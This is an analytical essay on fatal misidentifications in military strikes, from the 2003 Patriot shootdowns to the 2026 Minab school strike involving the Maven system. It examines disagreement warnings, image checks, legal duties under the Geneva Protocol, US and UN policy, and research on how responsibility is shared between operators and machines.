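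During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and then a US Navy F-18, killing all three airmen aboard. Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes both cases. Hawley, an engineering psychologist, had worked on Patriot since the 1970s, and the Army asked his laboratory to find out what had gone wrong.

Patriot's software mistakenly classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the battery was allowed to fire in self-defence. The operators had a symbol on a radar display and, according to the British board of inquiry, about a minute to decide. There was no picture of the aircraft for image confirmation. A disagreement warning based on the same classification would not have triggered, because the operators had accepted that classification. A short delay might have saved the crew, because the board thought the software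 would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

After that shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before anything fired, so they put the launchers on standby, which kept them from firing, but left the batteries in automatic mode. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director, the officer supervising several batteries, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that they should prepare to fire. Because the system was in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. Its missile flew towards the false track, searched with its own seeker and found the F-18.

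Nobody had decided to shoot at that aircraft, so a disagreement warning would have had no human decision to contradict. A message saying "Ready will fire on this track" would have been more useful. The case also shows a general weakness of holds. If the control that ends the hold also releases the weapon, someone who only wants to keep the option of firing can fire by accident.

An Army board later found that there had been enough evidence to abort the missile in flight, and recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley calls this hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This very strong form of referral would probably have saved both aircraft. But a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission, so the rule effectively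 ended Patriot's role in the war, though no more missiles came.

Hawley reports that two of Patriot's 11 engagements in that war, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft, which is a rare clue to the base rate. With so few engagements, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 52 per cent. At 18 per cent, warnings from the system in the earlier example would be right two times in three instead of one in six. But the system would have needed evidence from outside Patriot's own classification, such as the Air Force's data on where its aircraft were.

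The crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg made a similar mistake over the Red Sea on 22 December 2024. After an attack by Houthi drones and missiles, they shot down an F/A-18 returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman because they mistook it for an anti-ship missile. Both aviators ejected and survived. The crew also fired at a second F/A-18 but missed. The Navy's investigation, released in December 2025, found that the decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to the captain. It also found that the captain had a poor grasp of the situation, that the people around him challenged him too little, and that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft had faults.

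An image would hardly have helped here either, because the crew was judging fast, distant contacts at night. But the carrier's staff knew that their jets were coming back to land. A warning such as "Friendly aircraft expected on this approach" could have passed that information to the crew, as long as it didn't depend on the same faulty equipment. The crew might still have dismissed it because, like the air-defence crews in the training exercises described earlier, they had just come under attack.

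### Buildings and cars seen from above

On 3 October 2015, a US AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for about half an hour. Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity that ran it, counted 42 dead. The intended target, a building the Taliban had reportedly seized, was several hundred metres away.

According to the US military's investigation, the aircraft had moved away after coming under missile fire, and at that distance its targeting system placed the given coordinates in an open field. The crew looked for the nearest large building that matched the description they had heard over the radio, and found the hospital. When the aircraft returned to its earlier orbit, the system pointed to the correct building, but the crew relied on the description instead.

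The crew had an image of the building throughout. At night, they could not see any sign that it was a hospital, and the image matched the description of the target well enough to strengthen their belief that they had found it. A daylight photograph of the intended building, shown next to the live view, might have revealed that they had the wrong one. If asked only to confirm that they were looking at "a large building", they would have said yes again.

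The gunship's own equipment held data showing that its coordinates and its gunners' aim pointed to different buildings. Software could have measured the distance between them and warned the crew without recognising a hospital. This is one of the easiest disagreements to detect in any of these cases. The crew had taken off early without loading the list of protected sites, and a failed data link kept them from receiving it. But about a minute before firing, they sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters, where staff had access to the list. Nobody there noticed the match, which a simple program could have found in well under a second.

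The charity's warning came too late to be of much use. It reached the US military about 12 minutes into the attack, and officers took roughly another 17 minutes to understand what was happening. A message from a protected site therefore needs to go directly to whoever can stop the weapon.

The evidence in the image was weaker in Kabul on 29 August 2021, when a US drone killed Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker, and nine others, seven of them children. The military had followed his white Toyota for about eight hours, believing he was preparing a bomb attack on the airport. The Air Force's inspector general investigated and blamed confirmation bias and poor communication, among other things. People watching the video had interpreted ordinary acts, such as handing over a computer bag, as signs of an attack.

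More or sharper video of the bag would not have shown what was in it. But the investigation found that a child was visible about two minutes before the launch, though the inspector general stressed that this was easy to miss. An image check for other people in the courtyard would have had a fair chance of finding the child, especially if software had marked every person in view. The check would have addressed the danger to the children more directly than the mistaken belief about Ahmadi, although finding a family around the car might have raised doubts about that belief too.

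No database is known to have listed the car as an aid worker's. According to CNN, the CIA warned the military that civilians were probably present, but only seconds before the missile hit. The inspector general recommended measures against confirmation bias in the teams that direct strikes. Assigning a sceptic would be one such measure, and may suit a case like this better than a classifier, because the mistake was misinterpreting a whole day's movements.

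Software can also start the mistake by flagging something people would have missed. In 2019, while US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, Maven's image recognition picked out a vehicle nearby. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the ground commander then called in an attack. Two farm labourers died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. The men were driving home from an olive press, by their own account. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

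The software correctly detected a vehicle. Someone then had to decide whose it was during a raid, and an infrared view of a moving van would have helped little with that. When the software detects something but has no evidence that it is hostile, the screen should show that limitation, for example with the label "vehicle, occupants unknown".

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. Investigators have published less about this case than about Kunduz. The Pentagon has not released its findings, although members of Congress were demanding them in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). US Central Command head Admiral Brad Cooper has said only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. Most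 of what is known comes from officials who spoke anonymously to reporters and from a UN fact-finding mission.

Counts of the dead differ. Iranian officials gave at least 175, according to The New York Times (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) put the number at about 180 in May. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports two later, lower counts. The local prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 schoolchildren and 26 teachers, and independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children.

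The strike hit the building it was aimed at, a school, but the label identifying that building as a military target was years out of date. The UN mission rejected the idea that a missile aimed at the neighbouring naval base had hit the school by accident (Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*). The New York Times's sources likewise said that the school building had its own label as a military target when the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) passed the data to Central Command, where officers used it to create the coordinates.

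The building had once been part of the base. Satellite images reviewed by The New York Times show that it was fenced off between 2013 and 2016. Watchtowers disappeared, three public entrances opened, and play areas and a sports field appeared on the asphalt. The walls were painted blue and pink. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation from September 2026, which found that the painted walls, football pitch and playground markings were already clear in a 2018 image. The newsletter is partisan and its headline goes further than Bloomberg's findings, but it gives the fullest account of them outside Bloomberg.

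An image would have shown the error, even if it was not new. The Decoder reports that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. If so, it was taken after the playground appeared, and a newer picture would have mattered less than having someone look at the old one and ask what marked the building as military.

An analyst did look in 2019, but recorded the change in a tool with no link to the official target database, MIDB. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in updates. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years late. According to The Decoder, at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB, and in the mid-2010s some of the target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old. The US Government Accountability Office had pointed out long-standing problems in 2020. The DIA had also given Iran's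 missiles priority over Iran's navy.

Several people or offices could still have caught the mistake.

| Check before the strike | What it could have found | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing old DIA data with newer imagery | Playground, public entrances | Investigators did not at first know why nobody had done it |
| Target vetting, an optional review of the intelligence | A label that no recent evidence supported | Unclear whether Central Command asked for it |
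| Final review, 24 to 48 hours ahead | Changes since the last picture | Unclear whether reviewers requested a computer comparison |
| Review by civilian-harm staff | The school's website and business listing | No such official reviewed the site |

The optional vetting step is the most puzzling. According to The Decoder, a former senior intelligence official told reporters it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it on the first day of a new campaign. Central Command did review its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone checked the intelligence behind them or just went through the list.

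The final review had a design fault that matters for disagreement warnings: its image comparison depended on reviewers already being suspicious. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes software that can compare satellite images pixel by pixel to find changes. Reviewers commonly used it on a target when they had noticed something odd. A reviewer who trusts an old label notices nothing odd, so the comparison would tend to run on targets that people already doubted. Running it on every planned target would have removed that dependence.

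The last row of the table reflects a decision to cut staff. Bloomberg found, according to Erfan's summary, that the Pentagon had cut its civilian-harm staff by about 90 per cent and that Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. The school was not hard to find, since it had its own website, according to Air Force Times, and turned up in a scan of Iranian business listings, according to Albergotti.

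### What part AI played at Minab

The accounts of AI's role conflict partly because they describe different systems and steps. The Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, combines satellite images, drone video, intelligence reports and target lists, and helps staff plan strikes. It includes Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, which searches and summarises documents. The Decoder reports that Maven and Claude together suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Defense One (2026) objected to early stories that treated Claude as the targeting system, when it was one part of Maven.

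In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and that it looked like a common human one. Albergotti's sources thought AI could have prevented it, because a wider search of public information would have found the school. By September, Bloomberg's sources in the Pentagon inquiry listed overreliance on AI among the causes, along with outdated intelligence, old imagery and staff cuts. *В США выявили цепочку ошибок, приведших к удару по школе в Иране* (2026), a report on the same investigation in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, gives a similar list.

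These claims can all be true. The wrong label came from a database that people had failed to update, and the compound had probably been on target lists for years. There is no public evidence that Maven misread a picture of the school. AI did increase the pace. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds, and Maven had cut the time needed to prepare and check target lists from hours to minutes. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes former officials who said in late November that the systems mostly did what they were programmed to do and that the people may have been unable to keep up.

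Bloomberg reported that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about the site. It didn't, and Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it. If that account is right, people took the lack of a warning as the result of a check that nobody had built. An interface can prevent this fairly easily by listing which checks have run on a target and which haven't, for example "Image comparison: not run. Last confirmed use of building: no record."

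A system could therefore have warned of a disagreement at Minab, but only by using information that Maven apparently couldn't reach. The 2019 note was in a separate tool, and the website was on the open internet. A classifier that used only the DIA label would have agreed with the planners and appeared to confirm their target.

### The changes to Maven

Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had made dozens of changes to the system since the strike. According to The Yeshiva World's summary, Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building has a military or civilian use. The military has also added more open-source intelligence, such as public websites and maps, and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike. Palantir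 said the aim was to catch errors "that human review missed", which is close to what a disagreement warning does.

The open-source material may be the most valuable of these changes, because it doesn't come from the database that was wrong. But Maven still can't correct that database. Officials say it also doesn't select or remove targets, and that commanders make those decisions. It is sensible to keep software from changing official records on its own, since a wrong correction could mislabel a school as a barracks or a barracks as a school. But this means a person has to correct the record after the system flags a building. If an analyst only removes the building from today's list, the next planner and any other system that uses the database will still see the old label.

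The workload also has to be realistic. The system in the earlier example gives 116 warnings for every 1,000 targets. If an analyst needs an hour to resolve each one, a day with 1,000 targets requires 116 hours of work, or about five people on duty around the clock. That is a small staff for a campaign of this size, but it is five times the size of the civilian-harm team that Central Command had left.

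Neither the Pentagon nor Palantir seems to have published how often the new flags are right, how many errors they miss, or what analysts do with them. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) gives an idea of how many people now need to understand the flags' limits. Some will reasonably assume that an unflagged target has been thoroughly checked, and that assumption is more tempting since the changes than it was in February.

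### Where the errors began

The cases fall roughly into three groups: those where a person made an error that a machine could have caught, those where a person accepted a machine's error, and those where both relied on the same bad information.

| Case | Would an image have shown the error? | Could the system have disagreed? | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | No usable image | Only with outside data or more time | Machine error that people accepted |
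| F-18, 2003 | No usable image | It could have warned what the order would do | Machine error, released by a misunderstood order |
| Kunduz, 2015 | Only beside a picture of the right building | Yes, from coordinates or the protected list | Human error a machine could catch |
| Barisha, 2019 | Probably not | No known contrary record | Correct detection, apparently misjudged by people |
| Kabul, 2021 | The child, yes; the driver's purpose, no | Only by pointing out the child | Human error a machine could partly catch |
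| Gettysburg, 2024 | Probably not | Yes, with reliable data from the carrier | Error shared by crew and equipment |
| Minab, 2026 | Yes | Yes, if linked to the 2019 note or public sources | Error shared by people and database |

Kunduz and Minab are the strongest cases for disagreement warnings. The software would have needed to compare two coordinates, or two records about one building, but not to be good at recognising hospitals or schools from the air. The Tornado shootdown is the strongest case against relying on the system's own classification as a safeguard, and the Gettysburg shootdown shows that position data can fail when a crew needs it.

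Image confirmation would have helped most at Minab, where there was time to look and a playground was visible. It would have helped almost not at all in the air-defence cases. In Kunduz the crew had a picture and fired anyway, which is probably the best real example of an image making a wrong belief more convincing.

These cases all ended in disaster or nearly did, so they can't show how many correct engagements the same warnings would have interrupted. A rule that flags every mismatch in coordinates would have caught the error at Kunduz, but it might also have flagged many strikes in which the crew was right and the coordinates were wrong, which investigators rarely write reports about.

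### Airwars and the strikes in Somalia

To find out whether AI changes the number of civilian deaths, researchers need to count strikes that went right as well as those that went wrong. Shabibi attempted something like this for Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, in a study published with The Intercept in November 2026. It compares US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after December 2017, when the US military introduced Maven's image recognition there. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) repeats the study's figures.

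| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 deaths reflect a higher rate per strike, which a few unusually deadly attacks could explain. The change in the share of strikes with reported casualties could also be due to chance. With numbers this low, a difference of that size would occur about one time in five even if the underlying risk had stayed the same.

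The rules for strikes also changed shortly before Maven arrived, when President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". This relaxed the requirement for near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians, which alone could explain both more strikes and more deaths per strike. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so outsiders can't compare those strikes with the others. The study acknowledges that this makes firm conclusions about AI's role "nigh impossible".

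The figures don't show that Maven caused deaths that would not otherwise have happened. They count against the claim that it made strikes safer, since a large benefit should have been visible in them, though looser rules could have hidden one. They are even weaker evidence about the safeguards considered here, because in 2017 Maven marked objects for people to look at and was not built to warn against their decisions. A log of which strikes used the software, what it displayed and whether anyone overrode it would allow a much better comparison. The Pentagon could keep such a log without publishing the details of any single strike.

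## Legal duties and responsibility when a warning is overridden

If an operator overrides a warning and kills a farmer, investigators will ask whether the operator was allowed to fire. The main rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on protecting civilians in wars between states.

Under the Protocol, people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. If they doubt whether a person is a civilian, they must treat that person as a civilian. If they doubt whether a normally civilian object, such as a house or school, is being put to military use, they must presume that it isn't. They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, as hospitals do.

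The Protocol binds more than 170 states, including Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and Ukraine. The United States, Israel and Iran have never ratified it, so it bound none of the three when the school at Minab was hit. India, Pakistan and Turkey are also outside it. But some rules bind every state as customary law, which grows out of what states generally do and accept as law. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considers the duties to verify and to cancel customary, including in civil wars. The rule on doubt is more contested. In its manual on the law of war, the Pentagon used to deny that this rule was customary, but in a 2023 revision it told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

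These duties protect civilians, not an army's own soldiers. An operator who overrides the warning "Friendly vehicle reported here" and kills American scouts has not breached the rules on civilians, but may face military discipline or a criminal charge at home.

### Does a warning create doubt?

The Protocol sets no numerical threshold for doubt. When Britain ratified it, it declared that the rule on persons applies only when substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the available information, and that the rule doesn't override the duty to protect one's own troops. In 2003, when trying General Stanislav Galić over the siege of Sarajevo, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether the attacker could reasonably have believed, from the information he had, that the person was a combatant.

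In the earlier example, where 18 of 116 warnings are correct, a warning raises the chance of a mistake from 2 to about 16 per cent. A commander could argue that a belief held with 84 per cent confidence is still reasonable. A critic could answer that a one-in-six chance of killing a farmer counts as doubt in any ordinary sense.

The duty to verify offers a way through. States commonly understand "feasible" to mean what is practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. At a quiet observation post, moving the aircraft to see into the back of the truck is feasible, and a warning makes it hard to justify not doing so. With the earlier figures for barrel shapes, an operator who looks after the warning and sees one can be about 99 per cent sure of the target instead of 84. If they see none, they can be only about 53 per cent sure, and it would be very hard to claim that no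 doubt remains. (This assumes that the software hadn't already used the same view.)

A crew under fire may have no feasible way to check the target again, and the law gives them more latitude in that case. But they must still take the warning into account, because it is part of the information they had.

How much doubt a warning creates depends on how often such warnings are right. If only 2 in 1,000 intended engagements were misidentifications, the same system's warnings would be right about one time in 50, and few lawyers would say that each one created substantial doubt. A force that has never measured how often its warnings are right can't tell its operators whether a warning creates substantial doubt in law.

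### When is an error apparent?

"Apparent" is a higher standard than "doubt". A message that is right one time in six doesn't make it apparent that the truck is civilian, but a warning that shows the operator the evidence might. If the message at Minab had been "Site has a school website" with the page attached, anyone who opened it would have found it very hard to claim afterwards that the error was not apparent.

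Information stored in software doesn't count legally until it reaches a person. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons, affirms that the law of war places obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, not on machines. The duty to verify targets discourages militaries from leaving out warnings, even though they would seem to benefit because nothing would then become apparent to their operators. Lawyers disagree about whether this duty ever requires a state to buy better equipment, but a force that leaves a working check switched off will struggle to show that it did everything feasible. A court could ask about a check like the image comparison at Minab, which reviewers commonly ran only when they were already suspicious.

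The duty to cancel an attack continues after launch if the weapon can still be stopped. Britain reads the duty as covering only people with the authority and practical possibility to cancel the attack. A warning sent to an analyst who can't reach the crew may therefore not create a duty for anyone in time to stop the weapon.

### Whether a log helps or harms the operator

An honest mistake is usually not a war crime. Prosecutors generally have to show that the attacker meant to hit civilians or, at some tribunals, was reckless about hitting them. In the Galić case, the judges held that if a victim's status was in doubt, the prosecution had to show that no reasonable person could have believed the victim was a combatant. After US forces struck a hospital in Kunduz, the US military disciplined 16 people but charged nobody with a crime, because its investigators found that none of them had known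 it was a hospital.

A logged override can weaken that defence because the log shows that the operator received a warning, when it arrived and how quickly they dismissed it. An operator who pressed "continue" after half a second will find it hard to argue that they weighed the evidence.

The log can also protect an operator who checked the image before overriding the warning. It can record the image on the screen, the second view the operator asked for, the reason they gave and the time they had. Without the log, investigators must judge the decision from people's memories and the knowledge that the victims were civilians.

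Investigators may misjudge overrides if they review only the strikes in which someone died. If operators override all 116 warnings in the example, investigators who later examine the 18 strikes on civilians will find a correct warning in every file. The operators will look reckless because nobody has examined the 98 cases in which the warning was false. To judge an override fairly, investigators need the system's whole record as it stood on the day of the override, including how often it had been wrong in similar conditions.

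Operators will adapt to what the log reveals. Overriding a warning and killing a civilian leaves evidence against them, while obeying a false warning usually leaves none, so they have a reason to obey. When the warning is against firing, this makes them more cautious, which is often welcome outside an emergency. The same incentive would do real harm if the system also objected to decisions to hold fire. An operator who spared a truck labelled "hostile" would have an override on record if the truck were later used to kill soldiers, and might fire to avoid that.

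Some of the responsibility belongs to the operators' superiors. Under the group's draft, responsibility can't be transferred to machines, and states must have effective ways to investigate incidents. If operators override nine warnings in ten for months and their commander does nothing, an inquiry should ask why the commander kept using that system.

### What the US directive requires

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the directive described at the start, sets US policy on these interfaces. It requires interfaces to be understandable, which includes showing clearly which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. In the Patriot shootdown of the F-18, nine years before the first version of the directive, the officer who ordered the launchers to "ready" evidently didn't know that the system would then fire.

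The directive requires realistic trials against opponents who adapt. After the first operational tests, any change to the system requires new testing to check that critical safety features haven't got worse. If a disagreement warning counts as such a feature, a software update that made the classifier better at finding tanks would also have to be tested for its effect on the warnings. The military must also watch for changes in the operating environment that call for more tests, such as a move from desert to snow.

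The rule that a system must stop or ask the operator when it can't keep within the intended limits is a kind of hold. But it applies only when the system departs from what people intended, so it doesn't cover the strike on the village road, where the operator intends to hit the truck.

Under the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Semi-autonomous weapons, for which a person selects every target, are exempt from this review but must still meet the testing and interface rules. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review for urgent military need. The directive also excludes systems that aren't weapons, which probably leaves out planning software such as Maven. If so, the Pentagon's main rules on interfaces didn't cover the interface that mattered most at Minab.

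The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the directive's central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", has no clear definition. The directive also gives no figure for how often an operator and interface together must catch a misidentification. It leaves minimum standards of risk and reliability to the department's research officials.

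It doesn't seem to have been revised in 2026. The deadline in the June presidential memorandum passed in early September, but no new version appears to be public. In late July, Just Security was still arguing that the definitions needed an update.

On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill. If Congress passes it, the bill would write the directive's review process into law. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft also requires systems to give operators adequate monitoring data and to keep records of target selection data and the logic behind it. It would set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If the military counted each wrongful engagement that a warning prevented as a near miss, the repository could start to supply the base rate that nobody has published. The draft puts the Pentagon's operational testing office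 in charge of checking these systems, but the same year's budget request would cut that office by two thirds.

### The UN talks

The experts' group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus. At their review conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November 2026, the states did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States and Russia were among those opposed, although campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The experts will instead draft a text in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether it should be binding. Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of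 a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

The 2025 draft comes fairly close to addressing warnings. It says that states "should" provide understandable interfaces, train operators in what the autonomous functions can and can't do, make sure that weapons can be deactivated in time, and reduce automation bias "as much as possible". Nothing in the draft requires a system to show a picture of the target or to object to a human decision.

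The draft also defines an autonomous weapon as one that identifies, selects and engages a target without human intervention in those tasks. A weapon that fires only when an operator orders it to would not meet this definition. The draft would therefore cover few of the cases where someone is there to receive a warning, though it would cover many of the cases where no one is.

The experts produced a newer draft in July 2026. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC praised the draft's provisions on human judgement and control, on testing in realistic and variable conditions, and on making a weapon's operation traceable and explainable. It also asked the experts to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule limiting other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships.

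The second addition is meant to address misidentification. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then goes back to carrying civilians. The bus looks the same throughout, just as a farmer's pickup looks the same whether or not a fighter is driving it. Under the proposed limit, an autonomous weapon couldn't attack either vehicle, so people would still make the identifications that are hardest to make from images. They would sometimes make mistakes, which warnings could help catch.

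### Measuring the operator's share

Law and policy assume that the person who gives the order contributes something of their own. Douer and Meyer distinguish two meanings of "responsibility". Role responsibility is the set of duties someone has been given and must answer for. Causal responsibility is how much their actions influence what happens. An operator can have full role responsibility and very little causal responsibility, for instance when everything they know about a target comes from the machine and they can't check any of it.

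Their model measures the second kind as the share of uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the machine's contribution is known:

human share = H(outcome given the machine's output) / H(outcome).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For an outcome with two possibilities, one of which has probability p,

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. The human share is 1 if an observer can learn nothing from the machine's output about whether the weapon will fire, and 0 if the observer can predict it with certainty from that output.

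Suppose half of all detected vehicles are targets, and the operator decides whether to fire or hold. The operator alone is right 90 per cent of the time, and the operator's and machine's errors are unrelated. A machine that is right 70 per cent of the time will agree with the operator in 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66 per cent of cases. The table shows the results for that machine and for a better one.

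| Machine's accuracy | When they disagree, the operator | Decision matches the machine | Human share | Decisions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Never gives way | 66% | 92% | 90% |
| 95% | Never gives way | 86% | 58% | 90% |
| 95% | Gives way half the time, at random | 93% | 37% | 92.5% |
| 95% | Always gives way | 100% | 0% | 95% |

The more accurate machine lowers the human share from 92 to 58 per cent even though the operator behaves as before. If the operator then defers completely, which gives the best decisions in this example, the share is zero, even though the operator still has full authority and presses the button every time. Douer and Meyer find that the human share is often low even when people keep major functions, and conclude that broad policies of keeping a human in the loop are misleading.

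That criticism of such policies is fair, but the second row also shows a weakness in the measure. The operator there ignores the machine altogether, and the share falls only because the operator and the machine are both accurate and so tend to agree about the same truck. It would be odd to call that operator less responsible. The model also assumes constant conditions and leaves out time, which operators often lack.

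For an overridden warning, the larger difficulty is that the measure averages over many future events, whereas an inquiry concerns one past event. Douer and Meyer describe an older model that applies to past events. It sets a person's responsibility at 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes to the situation, mainly to what others did, that would have made the person's choice decisive. If an operator overrides a warning and destroys the truck, their choice was already decisive, so N is 0 and their responsibility is 1. If two operators could each have fired and both did, N is 1 and each has a responsibility of one half. An operator who almost always defers to the machine can therefore have a tiny average share of responsibility and still be fully responsible for the one override that killed a farmer.

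### Who people hold responsible

Two sets of experiments from 2026 seem to disagree about whether working with an AI makes people feel more responsible or less.

In *Don't blame me* (2026), Faas, Uth and colleagues had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone. Each participant watched ten flights in which a problem arose and had seven seconds to pick one of six remedies. For some participants, a simulated AI greyed out options it had classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. In the last flight, every option led to a crash, and participants then rated how responsible they felt.

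Participants with one option felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, and the differences among those three groups were not significant. The effect was large, as the published test statistic (H = 98.87) implies that the number of options accounted for about 36 per cent of the variation in people's ranked answers. People with one option also decided faster and caused fewer crashes in the first nine flights. Participants could always reject every option, but did so in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions, probably because doing nothing wouldn't have saved the drone.

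Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four studies with about 1,800 people in total. Participants imagined a two-member team at a bank that had made a harmful lending error, such as discriminating against applicants, but it was unclear which member had caused it. One member was human, either the participant or someone else, and the other was either an AI or another person. Participants rated the first member's responsibility from 0 to 100.

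| Study | Whose responsibility | Human teammate | AI teammate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Own | 40.8 | 47.8 | 7.0 |
| 2, serious harm | Someone else's | 51.4 | 65.6 | 14.2 |
| 2, minor harm | Someone else's | 53.8 | 65.0 | 11.1 |
| 3 | Own | 48.5 | 58.9 | 10.4 |
| 4 | Someone else's | 55.1 | 64.1 | 9.0 |
| 4 | Own | 45.3 | 55.6 | 10.3 |

People held the human more responsible when the teammate was an AI, even when they were that human themselves. The researchers did not preregister the studies, but the result recurred in all six comparisons.

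Faas and colleagues gave every participant an AI and varied how much choice it left them, while Nyilasy and colleagues varied who the teammate was without changing the person's choices. The drone participants had also just made the decisions themselves, whereas the bank participants read about an error whose cause was unclear.

The results are consistent with each other if people hold responsible whoever seems to have been free to act differently. A person with only one button to press doesn't seem free. When a person works with an AI, the person seems to be the one who could have acted differently, because participants in the second bank study saw the AI as less autonomous than a human colleague.

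Neither team tested an override, but the same explanation suggests what would happen. An operator whose only active button is "confirm" may feel that the machine made the decision, which is another reason to make "hold" and "I can't tell" real options. An operator who overrides a warning has visibly chosen to go against advice, and both the operator and investigators will probably blame that choice most. Sometimes they will be right. But if the warning was the hundredth that week and nearly all the others were false, much of the fault lies with the people who set the threshold and kept the system in use. Douer and Meyer borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little power to control.
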